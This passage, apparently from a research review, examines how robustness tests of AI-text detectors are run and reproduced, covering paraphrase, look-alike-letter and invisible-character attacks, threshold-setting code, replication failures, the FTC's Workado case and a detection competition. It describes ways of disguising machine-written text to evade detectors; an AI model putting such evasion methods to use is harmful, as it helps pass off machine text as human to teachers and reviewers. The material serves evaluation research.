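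A good description is enough to reproduce a character-insertion attack but not a paraphraser, whose output depends on the model's weights as well as the code around it. RAID's paraphrase attack uses a downloadable model, so researchers can rerun it on new texts. DetectRL's translation attack sends each text through Google Translate and back. Google can change that service at any time, so publishing the code does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the attack.

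### Why fixed tests are not enough

A developer who knows which altered texts a test will use can train a detector on similar ones or add a rule that removes the changes. The detector's test score will improve, but an adaptive attacker can find another way past it, for example by querying it after each edit or training a paraphraser to lower the scores it gives to texts.

Security researchers generally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, just as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. Stopping last year's attacks shows only that those attacks no longer work, and an attacker has no reason to keep using them. Security researchers therefore consider a defence untested if it has been tried only on fixed examples.

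Two experiments with ordinary text classifiers illustrate the difference. In the reevaluation study, Morris and colleagues used TextFooler to produce 7,382 altered film reviews and added them to a classifier's training data. When they reran the attack on the retrained classifier, using 1,000 new reviews, they found no significant improvement in robustness. The classifier would probably have done much better on the altered reviews it was trained on. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) also reports that training on altered texts gave no protection against GeneticAttack, although TextFooler's developers found that such training helped.

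Training can help more if the attack program keeps producing new examples as the classifier changes. *TextAttack* describes training a classifier this way with DeepWordBug, which alters characters. The classifier's accuracy under a new DeepWordBug attack rose from 23% to 45%. Under TextFooler, which replaces words, it rose only from 2% to 13%, so training against one kind of attack gave little protection against another. Accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77% to 73%.

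Even with a fixed set of attacks, a detector's average performance may not show how it performs when an attacker chooses the most effective one. The following table uses Shill and Nandi's published true positive rates for RAID, at a threshold set for a 1% FPR. The third column averages their results over all eleven attacks, and the last shows the lowest result for any single attack. RADAR is a classifier that its developers trained against a paraphraser.

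| Detector | No attack | Average of eleven attacks | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 62% | 16% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 69% | 47% | 6% |
| Average log-probability | 21% | 22% | 6% |
| RADAR | 24% | 16% | 0% |

The attacks did not lower the log-probability detector's average detection rate, but only because its rate rose to 95% on texts with invisible characters, which offset losses under most of the other attacks. An attacker who knew that this detector was in use would avoid invisible characters. Some of the lowest results would improve if the detector cleaned its input, but Binoculars would still catch only 30% of texts with synonyms. These attack programs were not designed for any of the four detectors. The purpose-trained paraphraser from 2026 left an average of 0.1% of texts detected, which shows how much worse a targeted attack can be.

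Adaptive testing makes detectors harder to compare because each one faces different texts, and the results depend on the tester's skill and computing budget. A failed attack may mean only that the tester missed a better one. Many people who try to disguise machine-written text have neither the knowledge nor the patience to tailor an attack, and Dugan and colleagues' weaker attacker is a reasonable model of them. Fixed tests are useful for comparing detectors under the same conditions, but showing that a detector can withstand someone determined to evade it requires adaptive tests as well.

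### MGTEVAL

A common framework can at least record the choices that papers omit. *MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) presents a platform that builds datasets, applies attacks, and trains and scores detectors. It includes 12 attacks and 26 detectors. Users can import human texts, generate machine counterparts, and adjust settings such as the share of words an attack changes.

The attack module stores each altered text with the identity of its source text and the type of attack. Its standard record also has fields for the text's label, language and generator. A researcher can compare a passage before and after an attack, or find all the paraphrased texts by one model. These records would have made it easier to find the mixture of letter and word changes in DetectRL's homoglyph texts, although an attack label alone would not have revealed it. The platform also saves each run's configuration,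 random seed and output files.

Pairing the texts makes it possible to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correctly classified texts that the detector gets wrong after the attack. The platform uses the same threshold for both versions, so a changed verdict can't come from adjusting the detector between tests.

MGTEVAL's attack module changes only machine-written texts, so it cannot produce the altered human texts that revealed so many false alarms in Shill and Nandi's tests. Li and colleagues chose this design to avoid distorting the human texts and to keep the comparison clean. Every study that uses a standard framework can inherit a limitation like this.

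Li and colleagues also acknowledge that fitting many detectors into one system may change their original settings, so results can differ from those in the original papers. The platform has a fixed set of attacks and does not yet support tests in which attack and defence adapt to each other. The paper's experiment shows that the platform can run 26 detectors under the same conditions, using 200 test texts, half human-written and half machine-written. None of these texts had been attacked, so the experiment gives no robustness results for the attack module.

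## Detector weights, training scripts and commercial services

A robustness test needs a detector as well as attacked texts, and a detector's name, like an attack's, doesn't identify the exact version used. The exact record of a trained classifier is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With only the training script and data, someone can build a similar detector, but small differences in the data, software or random seed may make it behave differently. The equivalent record for a metric-based detector is the exact language model it runs on. Commercial services usually don't give customers the weights, training script, training data or underlying language model.

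### Rebuilding a detector from AuTexTification

AuTexTification was a 2023 competition in detecting machine-written English and Spanish. Przybyła and colleagues submitted a competitive entry and published a paper and their code. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) tried to reproduce the entry's results in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*.

The English detector runs each text through four versions of GPT-2. For each of the first 128 tokens, every version gives three numbers: the log-probability of the actual token, the log-probability of the most likely token, and the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was. A small neural network processes these twelve numbers token by token. A variant called "Hybrid" combines this network with a RoBERTa classifier that processes the text itself. "Hybrid+" also uses how common each word is and whether a grammar checker would change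 it.

Skurla and colleagues ran the published code and also wrote their own version, working mainly from the paper and checking details against the code. The results in the table are macro F1 scores, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine texts.

| Variant and language | Original paper | Published code | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, English | 0.740 | 0.603 | 0.810 |
| Hybrid+, English | 0.810 | 0.699 | 0.796 |
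| Hybrid, Spanish | 0.680 | 0.659 | 0.717 |
| Hybrid+, Spanish | 0.710 | 0.655 | 0.743 |

The replication used unattacked texts, so it tested detection rather than robustness. But robustness claims depend on comparing a detector's scores before and after an attack, and the "before" score for the English Hybrid varies by 0.207 between versions of the same detector. In DetectRL-X, four kinds of paraphrase together lowered Binoculars' F1 score by slightly less than that.

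The differences also affect what a reader would conclude about the design. Word frequency and grammar raise the English score by 0.070 in the original paper but lower it by 0.014 in the rebuild. When Skurla and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the two variants averaged 0.788 and 0.793, which is no difference given how much the runs varied. The network that uses only GPT-2's numbers did better than either, at 0.887, but the original paper gave no test score for it.

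Skurla and colleagues found several possible causes:

- **Data split.** The paper describes setting aside a random 20% of the training texts for validation, which means monitoring the detector's progress during training. The code sets aside texts on particular topics instead.
- **Early stopping.** According to the paper, the developers kept the first version of the detector whose validation score came within 0.01 of the best. The code has no such rule. It goes through the training data 20 times and saves a set of predictions after each pass, without indicating which set the team submitted.
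- **Withdrawn models.** By November 2025, two Spanish versions of GPT-2 were no longer available in their original form. The replacements had different vocabularies and training data.
- **Unlisted features.** Other variants of the detector use statistics about grammar, such as counts of parts of speech. The paper describes these only by type, and the code leaves them out. The rebuild ended up with 163 such features for English detection, against 165 in the paper, and 311 for Spanish, against 299.
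- **Library versions.** Different releases of the software that labels the grammar can produce different labels. Skurla and colleagues also saw small changes in output between versions 4 and 5 of Transformers, a widely used library for running language models.

They did not test these causes one at a time, but some can't explain the English Hybrid's low score of 0.603. That variant doesn't use the Spanish models or the unlisted grammar statistics, and Skurla and colleagues added the early-stopping rule to the published code before they ran it. The data split or the library versions could still explain the score. Skurla and colleagues also raise the possibility that the published code is not the final version.

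The split could matter a good deal because the competition trained detectors on legal texts, tweets and Wikipedia articles but tested them on news and reviews. When Skurla and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with a newer language model, the English Hybrid scored 0.952 on the validation texts and 0.708 on the test texts. A validation score that high is little help in choosing the training pass that will work best on unfamiliar kinds of writing, so a different split could easily lead to a worse choice.

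Some of the variation is chance. Over three seeds, the rebuilt English Hybrid's scores averaged 0.788 with a standard deviation of 0.034, so the paper's 0.740 is not surprisingly low, but the published code's 0.603 is. The published code also scored below the paper's results in all eight comparisons, including four on a separate task of identifying which model wrote a text. That pattern suggests a systematic difference. The rebuild scored above the paper's results in five of the eight, though Skurla and colleagues had the correct test labels, which the original entrants did not have during the competition.

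### How often published code works

Skurla and colleagues cite a study that reproduced only 25% of a set of language-processing papers with open code. In that study, *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics* (2022), Arvan, Pina and Parde picked eight papers at random from a major 2021 conference, where 723 papers had linked to code, and reproduced two. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

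Arvan and colleagues also defined success generously, counting any result. One of the two successes was a question-answering system trained on very few examples. The paper reports an F1 score of 33.2 for one model, but they got 5.8. For the other success, they could run only one pass through the training data instead of 200, but their accuracy was within three points of the published figure.

The six failures had ordinary causes. Two releases didn't indicate which files produced which results. One needed a download that no longer existed, and another relied on an abandoned scoring package whose installation instructions had disappeared. A fifth crashed after running for about an hour. The sixth needed several graphics processors and stopped with an error. Its developers eventually supplied a fix, but too late for Arvan and colleagues to try it. Queries about four of the papers went unanswered.

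The largest studies come from computer security. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 machine-learning papers published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 had code available. They followed the instructions for each release, allowing up to an hour for debugging and ten hours for training. They could not get 56% of the releases to run. Another 18% ran but lacked necessary settings or outputs, and 4% gave different results.

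Only 17% of the releases included a trained model, and only 22% specified which data belonged to the training and test sets. If a release has neither, someone who reruns the code has to train a new model on a somewhat different set of examples.

The newer *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,009 papers on all kinds of security research from four other conferences. About 35% of the available code ran. The table compares these studies with an older one by Wieling, Rawee and van Noord (2018), which has the same main title as Arvan and colleagues' paper.

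| Study | Papers whose code was available or tested | What counted as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieling and colleagues, 2018 | 10 | Results close to those in the paper | 6 |
| Arvan and colleagues, 2022 | 8 | Any results | 2 |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2023 | 298 | Within 5% of the paper's figure | 59 |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2025 | 579 | Within 10% of the paper's figure | about 78 |

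The success rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different standards and studied different fields. A failure also doesn't mean the original result was wrong. Someone with more time or expertise might have got the code working, and a few releases needed equipment the testers didn't have. But a reader who wants to check a detector paper will usually face similar limits, and most of these releases were not usable within them.

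### Promised files and broken links

Some researchers, like Shill and Nandi, promise their code "upon acceptance", and some code never appears. In the 2023 security study, about 1% of the papers either promised code that had not appeared or linked to an empty repository, in some cases years after publication. All of those papers had been accepted. If a preprint is never accepted, its authors can keep an "upon acceptance" promise without releasing anything.

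Published files can also disappear. In the 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them for repositories from the previous four years. Readers of another paper had to request access by email, but the address no longer worked. In one repository, the instructions were marked "coming soon" and nothing had changed since 2020.

Weights and datasets are often too large for an ordinary code repository, so researchers may put them on personal storage. *Learning from Dictionary* (Li, Zhou and Xie, 2026) presents a multilingual detector called TASTE, trained against a program that swaps words for dictionary translations. The code is on GitHub, but the datasets and the trained detector share a single Google Drive link. The owner of files stored this way can delete them, restrict access or replace them. If these files disappeared, readers would lose both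 the detector and the data needed to train another.

Retraining would be a poor substitute anyway. TASTE reportedly beat eight other detectors by an average of 0.064 in F1 score across nine languages and eight types of attack. In Skurla and colleagues' rebuild, the English Hybrid+ had a standard deviation of 0.077 between random seeds. TASTE may be more stable, and an average over many tests varies less than a single score. Still, a reader who retrained TASTE once and found a smaller advantage could not tell whether the original claim was too high or that training run had happened to produce a worse detector.

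### Recomputing results from released logs

Good data can sometimes make up for missing code. In April 2026, Baumler and colleagues published a study in which 81 people edited drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini to sound like their own writing, and also wrote texts unaided. The researchers registered seven hypotheses in advance and measured how similar the texts were using LUAR-MUD, a model that represents an author's style as a list of numbers. They released the complete logs, including the texts and survey answers, but no analysis code.

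The following month, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, reported that they had recomputed the results using AI agents to write the new analysis. By their estimate, the whole project, including several experiments of their own, took about three hours. All seven hypotheses held up, with effects in the same direction as before. The correlation between how much people felt a text sounded like them and its LUAR-MUD similarity score was 0.244, the same as the published value.

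The sizes of the effects matched less well. One was −0.56 in the original paper and −1.17 in the new analysis. Maier and colleagues say that the original paper doesn't specify whether to average the similarities over all pairs of texts or first within each participant. It also doesn't record which revision of LUAR-MUD the researchers used. Maier and colleagues claim to have recovered three of the effect sizes exactly, but their table gives 0.52, 1.35 and 0.85, while the published values were 0.55, 1.42 and 1.14.

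They also knew the published results when they chose how to average, and they mention that their choice gives the published directions. A blind reanalysis would have been stronger evidence, but the logs still let outsiders confirm the main findings within weeks and identify the missing detail that probably caused most of the discrepancies. The study was about writing style rather than a detector's resistance to attack, but a robustness paper could allow the same check by releasing every text with its raw score.

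### The language model inside a detector

Metric-based detectors avoid the problems of retraining, but the choice of language model can reverse the apparent effect of an attack. Shill and Nandi tried RAID's homoglyph attack on Fast-DetectGPT with four different language models. The table shows how the attack affected the AUROC, first with only the machine texts altered and then with the human texts altered as well. The last column gives the share of altered human texts that the detector flagged, at a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on unaltered human texts.

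| Model inside Fast-DetectGPT | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, machine texts altered | AUROC, both altered | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 70% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 13% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1% |
| Falcon-7B pair | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 23% |

In the usual test, which alters only the machine texts, the attack raises Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by 0.230 with GPT-2 and lowers it by 0.304 with GPT-Neo. One paper could accurately report that look-alike letters make the detector almost perfect, and another that they reduce it nearly to chance. If neither named the language model, readers couldn't tell why the results differed.

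Altering the human texts as well removes the apparent improvement. When the detector uses GPT-2, it gives high scores to text with look-alike letters, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It therefore catches 61% of the altered machine texts, up from 38% before alteration, but also flags most of the altered human texts. When it uses GPT-Neo, it catches only 8% of the altered machine texts, down from 69%, and raises hardly any false alarms.

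The Falcon pair, the default in Fast-DetectGPT's reference software, was the best of the four on unaltered text. But when Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human texts, it flagged 99.9% of them, while GPT-Neo flagged 2%. A university that installed the default version after reading the GPT-Neo results could get a very different false-alarm rate from the one it expected.

### Why commercial detectors are hard to check

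Even customers of a commercial detection service may not know what model it uses. Outsiders can test such a service only by submitting texts and recording the results. All of the detectors in Shill and Nandi's study were publicly downloadable, so it provides no direct evidence about services such as Turnitin.

A test of a commercial detector can show how well the service worked on particular texts on a particular day. It can't be strictly reproduced, because the provider can change the model, the threshold or the cleaning step without changing the product's name. Someone who submitted RAID's texts to GPTZero today would be testing whatever the company runs now. A score different from the published one could reflect an improved detector, a new threshold or an error in the original test, and nobody outside the company can tell which unless the provider identifies its versions and keeps the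 old ones running.

Cost is another obstacle. Shill and Nandi scored about 27,000 RAID texts with each detector. A test of that size requires only computing time if the detector is downloadable, but it could be expensive if a service charges by the word or document, and researchers would have to pay again to retest the service after every update. Some products are available only through institutions, and a provider's contract may restrict automated submissions or the publication of test results.

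Small independent tests are still possible. In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested 12 publicly available tools and two commercial systems, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck. They concluded that the tools were neither accurate nor reliable, tended to label text as human-written, and did significantly worse when someone had disguised the machine text. These results describe the services as they were in 2023 and are no basis for judging the same companies' current products.

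Weber-Wulff and colleagues also noted that four companies each claimed to have the best detector on the market. One of the four was Content at Scale, which later changed its name to Workado.

### The Workado case

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed an order against Workado over advertising for its AI-text detector. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company had claimed that the detector was over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC charged the company with violating section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices.

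According to the FTC, Workado had also claimed that it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. But the complaint alleged that the company "did not build, train or finetune" the model, the security news site CyberScoop reported, and had taken it from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. The model's developers had trained it to classify academic writing. Independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general content, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*. Random guessing would have been 50% accurate if half of the test texts were machine-written.

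A customer could have discovered the poor accuracy by submitting texts of known origin. Checking the claim about training data was much harder, because it required knowing which model Workado used. The model was public and free to test, but Workado sold it under another name. CyberScoop adds that, alongside its detector, Workado advertised a professional version that could make AI text "undetectable".

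The FTC approved the final order after a public comment period that drew two comments. *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, gives the date as August 28, 2025. The case was settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The 53% figure also doesn't show how many of the errors were missed machine texts and how many were false accusations, which matters more to a student than overall accuracy.

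The order bars Workado from advertising the detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. According to *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (Dori, 2025), Workado must also keep records of that evidence and its testing protocol, tell subscribers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report every year for three years. The duties it lists don't include publishing the test texts or scores. If Workado makes a new accuracy claim, the FTC will have records to examine, but outside researchers will still have to test the detector on their own texts.

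## Thresholds and scoring code

A detector gives each text a score, and scoring code turns those scores into a result such as "catches 80% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate (FPR)". The code determines which human texts are used to set the threshold, how tied scores are treated and which groups of texts are compared. A paper may describe these choices in only a sentence or two, but they can make the same detector look almost perfect or barely better than chance under the same attack.

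### How RAID finds its thresholds

RAID's main metric is the true positive rate (TPR) at a 5% FPR, so the code first has to find the threshold at which a detector flags 5% of the human texts. Dugan and colleagues describe the search in their 2025 competition report. It starts at the mean score of the human texts, which about half of them should exceed, and moves the threshold in steps towards the target. Whenever a step overshoots, the code halves the step size and reverses direction. It stops when the FPR is within 0.05 percentage points of the target or after 50 rounds. If no threshold gets that close in 50 rounds, the code uses the one that gave the highest FPR below 5%.

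Here is an invented example with 200 human texts, a mean score of 0.30 and a first step of 0.10.

| Round | Threshold | Human texts flagged | FPR | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 90 | 45% | Up 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 44 | 22% | Up 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 18 | 9% | Up 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6 | 3% | Too far, down 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 11 | 5.5% | Too far, up 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.575 | 8 | 4% | Too far, down 0.0125 |
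| 7 | 0.5625 | 10 | 5% | Stop |

Sorting the scores and taking the one that exactly ten texts exceed would also set the threshold, without a search. A second programmer has to guess more to reproduce the search. The competition report describes it as the same algorithm as in the original RAID paper, but Dugan and colleagues wrote in that paper that it starts at 0.5, and neither description gives the size of the first step.

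The details of how code applies a threshold rarely matter when every text has a different score, but they can when many texts tie. With the threshold at 1.000, ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, flagged 52% of the human-written recipes. If the top score is exactly 1, code that flags texts "at or above" the threshold will produce that 52%, while code that flags only texts "above" it will flag none. ZeroGPT's overall FPR was at least 16.9% at every threshold the researchers tried, so its published TPR of 65.5% is not a result at a 5% FPR, and the RAID paper marks it with an asterisk.

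RAID scores all submissions with the same program. According to its software page, *raid bench*, a bot scores each file of predictions that a developer submits and posts the results.

### Two errors that readers can find in published tables

The RAID paper also lists each detector's FPR at several common thresholds, and ZeroGPT's is 0.90% at a threshold of 0.95. That conflicts with the floor of 16.9%, because raising a threshold never flags more texts.

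The most likely explanation is a wrong denominator. Dugan and colleagues report floors of 16.9% for ZeroGPT and 0.62% for Originality, another commercial service. These match 135 and 5 texts out of 800, which suggests that the researchers ran the services on 100 human texts from each of the eight sources. Dividing the same 135 false alarms by all 14,971 human documents gives 0.90%, the figure in the list. If this explanation is right, ZeroGPT's FPR at a threshold of 0.5 was about 27%, not the 1.42% in the paper. Anyone with the raw scores and the code could check this in minutes.

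MGTEVAL, the 2026 evaluation platform, reports inconsistent results for one of its 26 detectors, which uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next word. On 100 human and 100 machine texts, Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 72.5% and an F1 score of 69.61% for this detector. Both numbers are correct only if it flagged 63 machine texts and 18 human ones. Each of those 63 must then have scored above each of the 82 human texts that it didn't flag. That makes 5,166 of the 10,000 possible pairs, so the AUROC must be at least 0.52, but the table gives 0.18.

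The code probably interpreted the scores in opposite directions for accuracy and AUROC. High entropy tends to indicate human writing, and the platform learns this from training data before it calculates accuracy, but the AUROC calculation seems to have treated high entropy as a sign of machine writing. Reversing the direction gives an AUROC of 0.82. Li and colleagues cite the row as an example of severe degradation, although the detector may have worked reasonably well.

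### A separate threshold for every kind of text

RAID sets a separate threshold for each detector on each of the eight sources, and the competition did this using the human texts in the test set. In the 2024 tests, RADAR's threshold for a 5% false positive rate was 0.016 on recipes and 0.997 on film reviews.

A detector in use can't set its threshold this way, because the threshold has to be set before the texts arrive, and the incoming texts aren't labeled as human or machine-written. A service could keep separate thresholds for essays and news articles, but it would have to set them on older texts, and the FPR on new ones would differ. If it used one threshold for everything, some writers would face more false accusations than others. At a threshold of 0.5, RADAR flagged 3.5% of RAID's human texts overall. The per-source thresholds imply that it flagged more than 5% of the film reviews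 and less than 5% of the recipes.

At the same default threshold of 0.5, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 23.2% of human texts, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers flagged 15.8%. Dugan and colleagues concluded that anyone who deploys an open neural detector must first calibrate it on human texts from the setting where they will use it. GPTZero, by contrast, flagged no human texts at 0.5, so the researchers had to lower its threshold to between 0.03 and 0.13 to reach a 5% FPR. Its published TPR was therefore measured at thresholds where it flags texts much more readily than at 0.5.

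Setting thresholds on test data can also inflate results if a detector has already seen that data in training. The competition's organizers gave entrants links to the collections from which RAID's human texts came. A detector trained on the human test documents might give them unusually low scores, which would lower the threshold and raise the TPR even if the detector was no better on unfamiliar writing. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it unlikely to explain the high scores, because the test documents are a tiny fraction of those collections.

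### How few texts decide a 1% rate

The competition's test set has 200 human texts from each source, so an FPR of 5% means ten flagged texts. Suppose that a threshold would flag 5% of all texts of that kind. The share that it flags in a random sample of 200 has a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. Most samples would therefore show an FPR between 2% and 8%. For the same reason, a threshold that flags exactly ten of these 200 texts may flag four or sixteen of the next 200. Results averaged over all eight sources are steadier, since they rest on 1,600 human texts.

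At a 1% FPR, the threshold for each source depends on just two texts. If the true rate is 1%, about one sample in seven will contain no flagged texts, and about one in seven will contain four or more. One unusual document, such as a human-written poem full of stock phrases, can move the threshold and so change the TPR.

Li and colleagues go further and report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, with only 100 human texts. Each text is 1% of that sample, so an FPR of 0.1% allows no false alarms, and the result depends on the single highest-scoring human text. The detector TOCSIN caught 79% of machine texts at a 1% FPR and none at 0.1%. The drop to zero shows only that one human text scored at least as high as every machine text. A study would need 10,000 human texts to have even ten false alarms at a 0.1% FPR.

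### Attacking both classes

Most robustness tests alter only the machine texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. Shill and Nandi included altered versions of both, using nine detectors to score 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from RAID, along with all eleven altered versions of each.

The unaltered human texts were split in half. Each detector's threshold was the score that 1% of the first half exceeded, and the second half served as a check. At its threshold, Binoculars flagged 6 of the 720 texts in the second half (0.8%), 531 of the 720 unaltered machine texts (74%), and 886 of the 1,440 human texts with invisible characters (62%). Across all nine detectors, the thresholds flagged 1.1% of the human texts in the second half, so a badly set threshold can't explain the false alarms.

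Keeping the threshold fixed is essential. DetectRL (2024) also altered human texts, but it compared them with unaltered machine texts and chose a new threshold for every condition, using the one with the largest gap between TPR and FPR on the test texts themselves. If an attack raises the scores of all human texts, a threshold chosen this way rises too, so the results don't show the extra false alarms that a real user would see.

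The study calculates the AUROC in two ways. S(H) stands for a detector's scores on unaltered human texts, and S(Hₐ) and S(Mₐ) for its scores on human and machine texts after attack a:

- One-sided: AUROC₁(a) = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))
- Two-sided: AUROC₂(a) = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

Both the one-sided and two-sided versions give the probability that an attacked machine text scores higher than a human text. The one-sided version uses ordinary human texts, while the two-sided version uses human texts that have been through the same attack.

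### One detector and one attack

The table shows how invisible (zero-width) characters in RAID's texts affected the detector that averages log-probabilities, which the paper calls log-likelihood.

| Texts compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unaltered human and unaltered machine | 0.752 |
| Unaltered human and attacked machine (one-sided) | 0.996 |
| Attacked human and attacked machine (two-sided) | 0.576 |

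The detector had mostly learned to recognize the invisible characters, but someone running a standard test would stop at the second row and conclude that the attack had made a mediocre detector nearly perfect. At the threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, the detector flagged 98% of altered human texts (95% confidence interval: 87% to 100%), slightly more than the 95% of altered machine texts it flagged.

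Shill and Nandi also measured how far the attack moved the scores of human and machine texts. Their unit is the gap between the two groups' average scores before the attack, so unaltered human texts average 0 and unaltered machine texts average 1. In their example for invisible characters, the human texts rose by 2.3 units and the machine texts by 1.4. This put the groups at 2.3 and 2.4, almost level with each other and far above any ordinary human text.

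### Results for all 162 pairs

The nine detectors and eleven attacks made 99 pairs on RAID. Shill and Nandi then repeated the study on DetectRL, using its source files to avoid the mislabeled records in the ready-made sets. Six of DetectRL's own attacks plus invisible characters gave another 63 pairs.

| | RAID | DetectRL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector-attack pairs | 99 | 63 | 162 |
| One-sided AUROC gains | 22 | 17 | 39 |
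| Significant one-sided gains | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Significant two-sided gains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Significant two-sided losses | 39 | 54 | 93 |

"Significant" means that a 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero. To calculate the intervals, the researchers resampled the texts 1,000 times and set a new threshold each time. If the attacks had no effect, about four of the 162 comparisons would still show significant gains by chance, so chance can't account for all 31.

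The paper slightly overstates its result in two places. It reports no two-sided gains of any size, but its detailed figures include several small, non-significant rises. For example, the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL rose from 0.76 to 0.80 when both classes had extra paragraph breaks. A caption also describes every significant one-sided gain on RAID as a significant loss in the two-sided test, but this is true of only 16 of the 18. The other two became non-significant drops. On DetectRL, all 13 significant one-sided gains became significant losses.

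The same thing happened with translation, a more ordinary change than invisible characters. On DetectRL, translating machine texts into another language and back raised RADAR's one-sided AUROC from 0.921 to 0.956. When Shill and Nandi translated the human texts as well, the AUROC fell to 0.554, and RADAR flagged 37% of the human texts. Someone who writes in one language and submits a machine translation might run a similar risk of being flagged, although the study didn't test that directly.

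Changing text length can mislead in the same way. When the researchers cut machine texts to 50 words, RADAR's TPR rose from 24% to 74%, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of human texts of that length. A study that shortened only the machine texts would have missed these false positives and could have ranked RADAR the best of the nine detectors for short texts.

### When human texts should be altered

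MGTEVAL leaves human texts unaltered, which Li and colleagues say avoids needless distortion and keeps comparisons clean. They have a good case, because someone trying to evade a detector alters their own machine-written text and has no reason to alter other people's writing. MGTEVAL also keeps the original threshold when it scores attacked texts, which avoids the problem with DetectRL's method.

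To measure how many disguised machine texts will get past a detector, a researcher should alter the machine texts, keep the threshold fixed and report the TPR. The two-sided AUROC, which is computed after altering the human texts as well, can be misleading because honest writers haven't disguised their texts. On RAID, synonym substitution lowered Binoculars' AUROC from 0.85 to 0.67 in the one-sided test but only to 0.80 in the two-sided one, because it lowered the human texts' scores too. The share of machine texts that Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 30%.

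A university that wants to know whether a detector will wrongly flag students' work needs to test it on human texts altered in ways that students' essays might change before submission, and count how many score above the usual threshold. MGTEVAL's attack module doesn't alter human texts, but users can load texts they have altered elsewhere and use the platform to count the false alarms.

How much the second test matters depends on how many honest texts carry the alteration. If only cheats used invisible characters, a detector that flagged every text containing them would be doing its job, and the one-sided AUROC of 0.996 would be a fair description. For the log-probability detector, the overall FPR would be:

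- 1% if no honest texts had the characters
- about 2% if 1% of them did
- about 11% if 10% of them did

Shill and Nandi don't estimate how common such alterations are in honest writing. They also used RAID's version of the attack, which puts invisible characters throughout the text. An essay pasted from a website might contain only a few, and the study doesn't show how a detector would respond to so few.

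British spelling, misspellings, missing articles, altered capitals, changed digits, extra spaces, extra paragraph breaks and synonyms all left the false positive rate at 2% or below for every detector on RAID. The serious false alarms came from invisible characters, look-alike letters and paraphrase. Cleaning the text removes the invisible characters and most of the look-alike letters.

That leaves paraphrase, where it is less clear what counts as a false alarm. Shill and Nandi treat a human text as human even after a language model has rewritten it. A teacher who had banned AI writing tools might say the detector was right to flag it. Someone who had only asked a program to improve their grammar would probably disagree. The scoring code has to label such a text as either human or AI, and the FPR depends on that choice.

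### Checking the two-sided study

Shill and Nandi's study is a preprint, and they have promised to release every score, the lists of sampled texts, the random seeds and the analysis code after acceptance. Until then, readers cannot check some details. For example, the paper reports 243,254 scores for RAID after the removal of one document that a detector could not handle. Nine detectors and 27,029 texts should give 243,261 scores, and removing one document would leave 243,252 if it was dropped for all nine detectors, or 243,260 if it was dropped for only one. The discrepancy is far too small to affect the findings, but readers could find its source in the score files.

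Other researchers can test the main claim without waiting for the code, because both datasets are public, all nine detectors are downloadable, and the paper gives the formulas and the rule for setting the threshold. The original runs took about five hours on one high-end graphics processor, three for RAID and two for DetectRL. Altering the human texts as well therefore takes little computing time, at least for detectors that researchers can run themselves.

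## What detector builders gain from published attacks

Detector builders can use published attack code to see exactly what an attack changes, then write a cleaning step that reverses the change. They can also run the code to generate as many attacked texts as they want for training. Both methods work well against the attacks they were designed for. There is less evidence about how well they work against other attacks, and some of it is discouraging.

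### A competition with the attack code supplied

Dugan and colleagues ran a three-month competition, GenAI Content Detection Task 3, to test how well detector builders could do with full access to the attacks. They reported the results in January 2025. Nine teams entered 23 detectors. All nine had RAID's training texts, the original code for its eleven attacks, and the code for four existing baseline detectors. The test documents were new, but they came from the same generators, attacks and eight sources.

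The table shows the TPR of several detectors at a 5% FPR.

| Detector | No attack | All attacks | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters | Paraphrase | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos (v1.0.2) | 99.3% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| Pangram | 99.3% | 97.7% | 91.9% | 99.3% | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| Binoculars (baseline) | 79.0% | 71.3% | 37.7% | 99.1% | 80.3% | 43.5% |
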